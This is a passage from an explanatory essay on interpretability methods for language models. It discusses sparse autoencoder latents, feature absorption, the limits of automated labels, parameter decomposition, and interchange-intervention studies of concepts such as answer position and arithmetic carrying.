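Enlarging the dictionary and using more active latents both make the description longer. By Ayonrinde and colleagues' formula, an SAE with 16,384 latents, 80 of them active, needs 1,680 bits per token if each active latent's strength takes 7 bits. Quadrupling the dictionary raises this to 1,840 bits and tends to make general concepts less complete. Doubling the number of active latents instead raises it to 3,360 bits and tends to make general concepts more complete. We therefore can't tell from the total number of bits which SAE is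 more likely to have a reliable latent for "starts with S".

*Sparse but Wrong* (2025) argues that SAEs mix correlated concepts when too few latents are active, and also when too many are. To see why too few can be a problem, suppose concept B is present in half of the inputs that contain concept A, and the SAE can use only one latent, always at the same strength. A latent for A alone reconstructs half of these inputs perfectly and has a squared error of 1 on the others, or 0.5 on average. A latent for "A plus half of B" has a squared error of 0.25 on every input. The mixture has half the average error at the same sparsity, but it represents neither concept.

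No study seems to measure size, prediction, causal response and concept recovery on the same models, but SAEBench comes close. It measures how well the language model still predicts text when the SAE's reconstruction replaces the original activations. It also tests whether changing latents can make the model place Paris in Japan while still saying that people in Paris speak French. The SAEs did better on this intervention test with more than 400 active latents, well above the 50 to 150 that Karvonen and colleagues recommend as a compromise across all the measures. Some of the researchers explored an evaluation based on MDL, but description length is not among SAEBench's eight measures.

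### What does a good label show?

Automated label scores improved with larger dictionaries, while absorption got worse. The way the label scores are calculated probably explains much of the difference. In SAEBench, the language model GPT-4o-mini reads passages on which a latent is active and writes a short description of what they have in common. It then receives this description with 14 new passages and predicts which of them activate the latent. Four come from text known to activate it, and the other ten are random. According to Karvonen and colleagues, earlier research found that such judgements correlate with those of people.

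A description of a narrow latent is likely to do well on this test, because "pigs" is easier to apply than "mammals". The test also rarely detects absorption. If a "mammal" latent stays off for pigs, the four passages chosen because they activate the latent cannot reveal this, so one of the ten random passages would have to mention pigs. If one passage in 1,000 does, the chance of finding one among the ten is about 1%, so the label "mammals" will usually get full marks.

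A good score can even come from a network that has learned nothing. In 2025, Thomas Heap and colleagues reported that automated labels score about as well on SAEs for randomly initialised transformers as on SAEs for trained ones. This can happen because a random network still turns each word into a particular pattern of activations, so an SAE can have a latent that is active only on "short". The label "the word 'short'" would be accurate, but it would describe the input text rather than anything the network had learned.

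So these scores mainly test whether a label is a plausible summary of the inputs that activate a latent. To test whether a latent stands for a named concept, we have to start from the concept. For instance, we could take a list of mammals and count how many the latent detects. We could also subtract the score that the same procedure gives on a random network, to see how much of the result depends on training.

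### Labels for pieces of the weights

Bushnaq and colleagues' parameter decomposition of a small language model is some of the best evidence that a compact description can be readable. Many of its rank-one subcomponents have obvious names. One is active on the word "it", another on conjunctions such as "and" and "but", and another on words for positions in time, such as "December" and "2002".

They tested this more systematically with an odd-one-out task, in which a language model had to pick the one input that doesn't activate a subcomponent from among several that do. Random guessing would be right 20% of the time. Subcomponents scored about as well as the latents of transcoders trained in the usual way, and better than those of transcoders trained to preserve the whole model's output. This result depends on ignoring inputs where a subcomponent's causal importance is below 0.1. That seems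 reasonable, because leaving out these weak activations makes the model only slightly worse at predicting text.

The evidence on splitting is more impressive. Transcoders tend to use almost every latent they have, so a larger dictionary produces more and narrower latents. Bushnaq and colleagues repeated their decomposition with maximums ranging from about 19,000 to 156,000 subcomponents, and the number in use stayed between 6,500 and 7,000. The number active per token and the accuracy also hardly changed. This suggests that the number of parts depends on the network rather than on the maximum the researchers set, as we would expect if the method had found real parts of the network.

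However, the odd-one-out task has the same gap as the automated labels. A "mammal" subcomponent that misses pigs would still pass if the judge saw four other mammals and a chair. The requirement that researchers can remove unimportant subcomponents in any combination does not rule out absorption either. Suppose a weight matrix copies two signals, S for "starts with S" and W for the word "short", each with strength 1 when present. We can split the matrix in two ways:

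| | First part | Second part | Parts that matter for "short" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complete concepts | Reads S, writes S | Reads W, writes W | Both |
| Absorbed concept | Reads S minus W, writes S | Reads W, writes S and W | Only the second |

The parts add up to the same matrix in both rows, because in the second row the first part subtracts exactly the S that the second part adds. For the word "short", S minus W is zero, so the first part does nothing and can be removed without changing the output. The absorbed version therefore passes every removal test and needs fewer parts, although its first part misses "short". The example is artificial, since real signals vary in strength, but it shows that evidence against splitting isn't evidence against absorption. Running the first-letter test on the subcomponents would help settle whether absorption occurs in them.

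Some subcomponents also have a clear role that isn't a category of words. Two, both in an attention layer, matter on 96.7% and 99.8% of tokens, so a reader could learn almost nothing about what they do from a list of the inputs that activate them. But removing one greatly reduces the model's attention to recent tokens, and the two together seem to direct attention to the tokens just before the current one. Other subcomponents matter mostly near the start of a text, and Bushnaq and colleagues note that the automatic labels seem to omit this in two cases. People can name these roles, but only after studying where in the text a subcomponent is active or what happens when it is removed.

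### Is the concept missing from the SAE or from the network?

When no latent matches a concept, either the method missed the concept or the network doesn't use it. For "short", the evidence favours the first explanation. The probe found the "starts with S" direction in the activations, and the removal experiments showed that the model relied on that direction to name the first letter. The SAE had divided this concept between latents.

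The modular addition network is an example of the second, because it never checks whether the sum has passed 113. We can be fairly confident that the concept is missing because researchers know what the network does instead. A failed search for the concept would be much weaker evidence.

A probe alone cannot distinguish between the two explanations. It shows that a property can be worked out from the activations, but the network may never use that property. In the modular addition network, for example, the early activations contain both inputs, so a flexible enough classifier could work out whether their sum has passed 113.

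In *The Standard Interpretable Model*, Barbiero, De Felice and colleagues (2026) suggest testing whether a model's score for a concept rises when a change to the input makes a person apply the concept more strongly. For instance, enlarging an apple in a picture should raise the model's score for "size". Latent 6510 would fail this test if we replaced "long" with "short", because it stays off for both. But a network without the concept would also fail, so the test can detect a mismatch but doesn't show its cause.

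Barbiero and colleagues treat agreement about concepts and limited complexity as separate requirements, and a model can meet one without the other. Their example is a rule with a thousand conditions, each of which may be clear although nobody can follow the whole rule. A short rule can fail in the opposite way if its terms don't mean what their names suggest. The "starts with S" latent is a mild example of this.

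To test whether a network uses a concept, researchers have to change the concept inside the network and see whether the output changes accordingly. In a common method, called an interchange intervention, they run the network on two inputs and copy some of the activations from one run into the other. If those activations represent the concept, the output should change as though only the concept's value had changed.

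### Starting from a concept that the researcher declares

Muratore and Mathis (*Programmable Semantic Interventions*, 2026) developed a method to search for a chosen concept. The researcher writes down the answers that the concept can lead to and a rule for how those answers should change. One such concept is the position of the right option in a multiple-choice question. Suppose a question about the colour of coconuts has options labelled X, C, P and A, and the right answer is the second, C. If the researchers copy the position into this question from one whose right answer is the fourth option, the model should answer A.

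The method then searches for a small set of directions in the activations that has this effect. The usual approach, distributed alignment search, also needs an algorithm for the whole task and a list of question pairs with the answers the algorithm predicts. Muratore and Mathis pair questions at random and take the target from the model's own answers. With the same amount of data and training, the two methods did about equally well.

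They compared both with other ways of choosing what to copy. These are the percentages of interventions that gave the expected answer at each method's best layer. The carry is the 1 added to the tens column when the units add up to 10 or more. For example, 27 + 35 gives 62 with the carry and 52 without it.

| What the researchers copied | Position, Gemma-2-2B | Carry, Gemma-2-2B | Carry, Llama 3.1 8B |
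|---|---|---|---|
| Random directions | 33 | 26 | 26 |
| A selection of SAE latents | 65 | 44 | 55 |
| A selection of individual activations | 84 | 43 | 58 |
| Directions from distributed alignment search | 93 | 35 | 65 |
| Directions from Muratore and Mathis's method | 92 | 46 | 64 |

SAE latents recovered the position of the right option less well than the individual activations they are supposed to make easier to interpret. Other methods recovered this concept almost perfectly, so the low score reflects a limitation of the SAE more than of the language model. When a latent seems to be missing, we need to check whether another method can find the same concept in the same network.

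The results for the carry are weaker. No method did well on Gemma-2-2B, and the best result on Llama was 65%. The models may add without carrying, as the modular addition network does, or they may carry in a way that these methods can't find. In another experiment, Muratore and Mathis trained their method to set a concept directly instead of copying it. It produced the intended answer in 94.8% of cases for the position but only 63.7% for the carry. Guessing between the two possible answers for the carry would be right half the time. These results make it somewhat more likely that the models add without carrying, but a description of how they add would be better evidence.

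A mismatch can also arise because the labels describe the task rather than the network. Muratore and Mathis tested this with four-choice science questions. Gemma-2-2B answered about 80% of the training set correctly. They trained one version of their method on the right answers and another on the model's probabilities for each option. When they copied the position from questions the model had answered wrongly, the version trained on the model's probabilities transferred the model's wrong answer in 85.9% of cases, compared with 72.1% for the version trained on the right answers.

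"The position of the option that the model chooses" therefore describes what they had found better than "the position of the right option" does. The two differ whenever the model makes a mistake. A benchmark that scores only the right answers would not show this difference. The version trained on the right answers even did slightly better on the standard benchmark, with 71.5% compared with 70.0%.

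A network may also have a concept but not always depend on it. After training their method on questions with one kind of option label, Muratore and Mathis tested it on others. With lowercase letters, every intervention worked. Copying the position from a question with digits as labels into one with the original labels worked more than 92% of the time, but copying in the other direction worked less than half the time. The model answered 95% of the digit questions correctly, so it must have had some other way of reaching the answer.

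### How flexible may the translation be?

Interchange tests depend on an assumption about how networks encode concepts. Denis Sutter and colleagues argued in 2025 that without one, the tests prove very little, because a flexible enough translation between activations and concepts can align almost any network with almost any algorithm. For example, a layer might hold two numbers but not yet have added them. A complicated translation could add the units digits and report whether there is a carry. If we then changed the carry, the translation could replace the activations with those for a different pair of numbers that gives the answer we expect. The test would succeed even though the translation had done the arithmetic.

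Muratore and Mathis allow only linear translations for this reason. For the science questions, they used 16 directions, each with one number for every activation. Gemma-2-2B has 2,304 activations per token at each layer, so the translation contains 36,864 numbers. That is enough to pick out a pattern, but a linear translation can't carry out the steps of a calculation, such as checking whether two digits add up to at least 10.

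A short description of the network doesn't guarantee that its parts match our concepts. Limiting the size of the translation between those parts and our concepts makes a match more convincing, because less of it can come from the translation itself. But a network might encode a concept in a way that no linear translation can recover. A failed search therefore wouldn't show that the concept is missing, and loosening the limit would make a successful search less informative.

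Even a linear translation can be misleading. Muratore and Mathis point out that more than one set of directions may pass the test, and that changing some directions can alter the output through a route unrelated to the concept. Their method also works best when the possible answers are few and easy to list. For the carry, the researcher has to solve each addition problem to write down the answers. For a more abstract concept, such as whether a statement is sarcastic, it may be hard to say which outputs should change.
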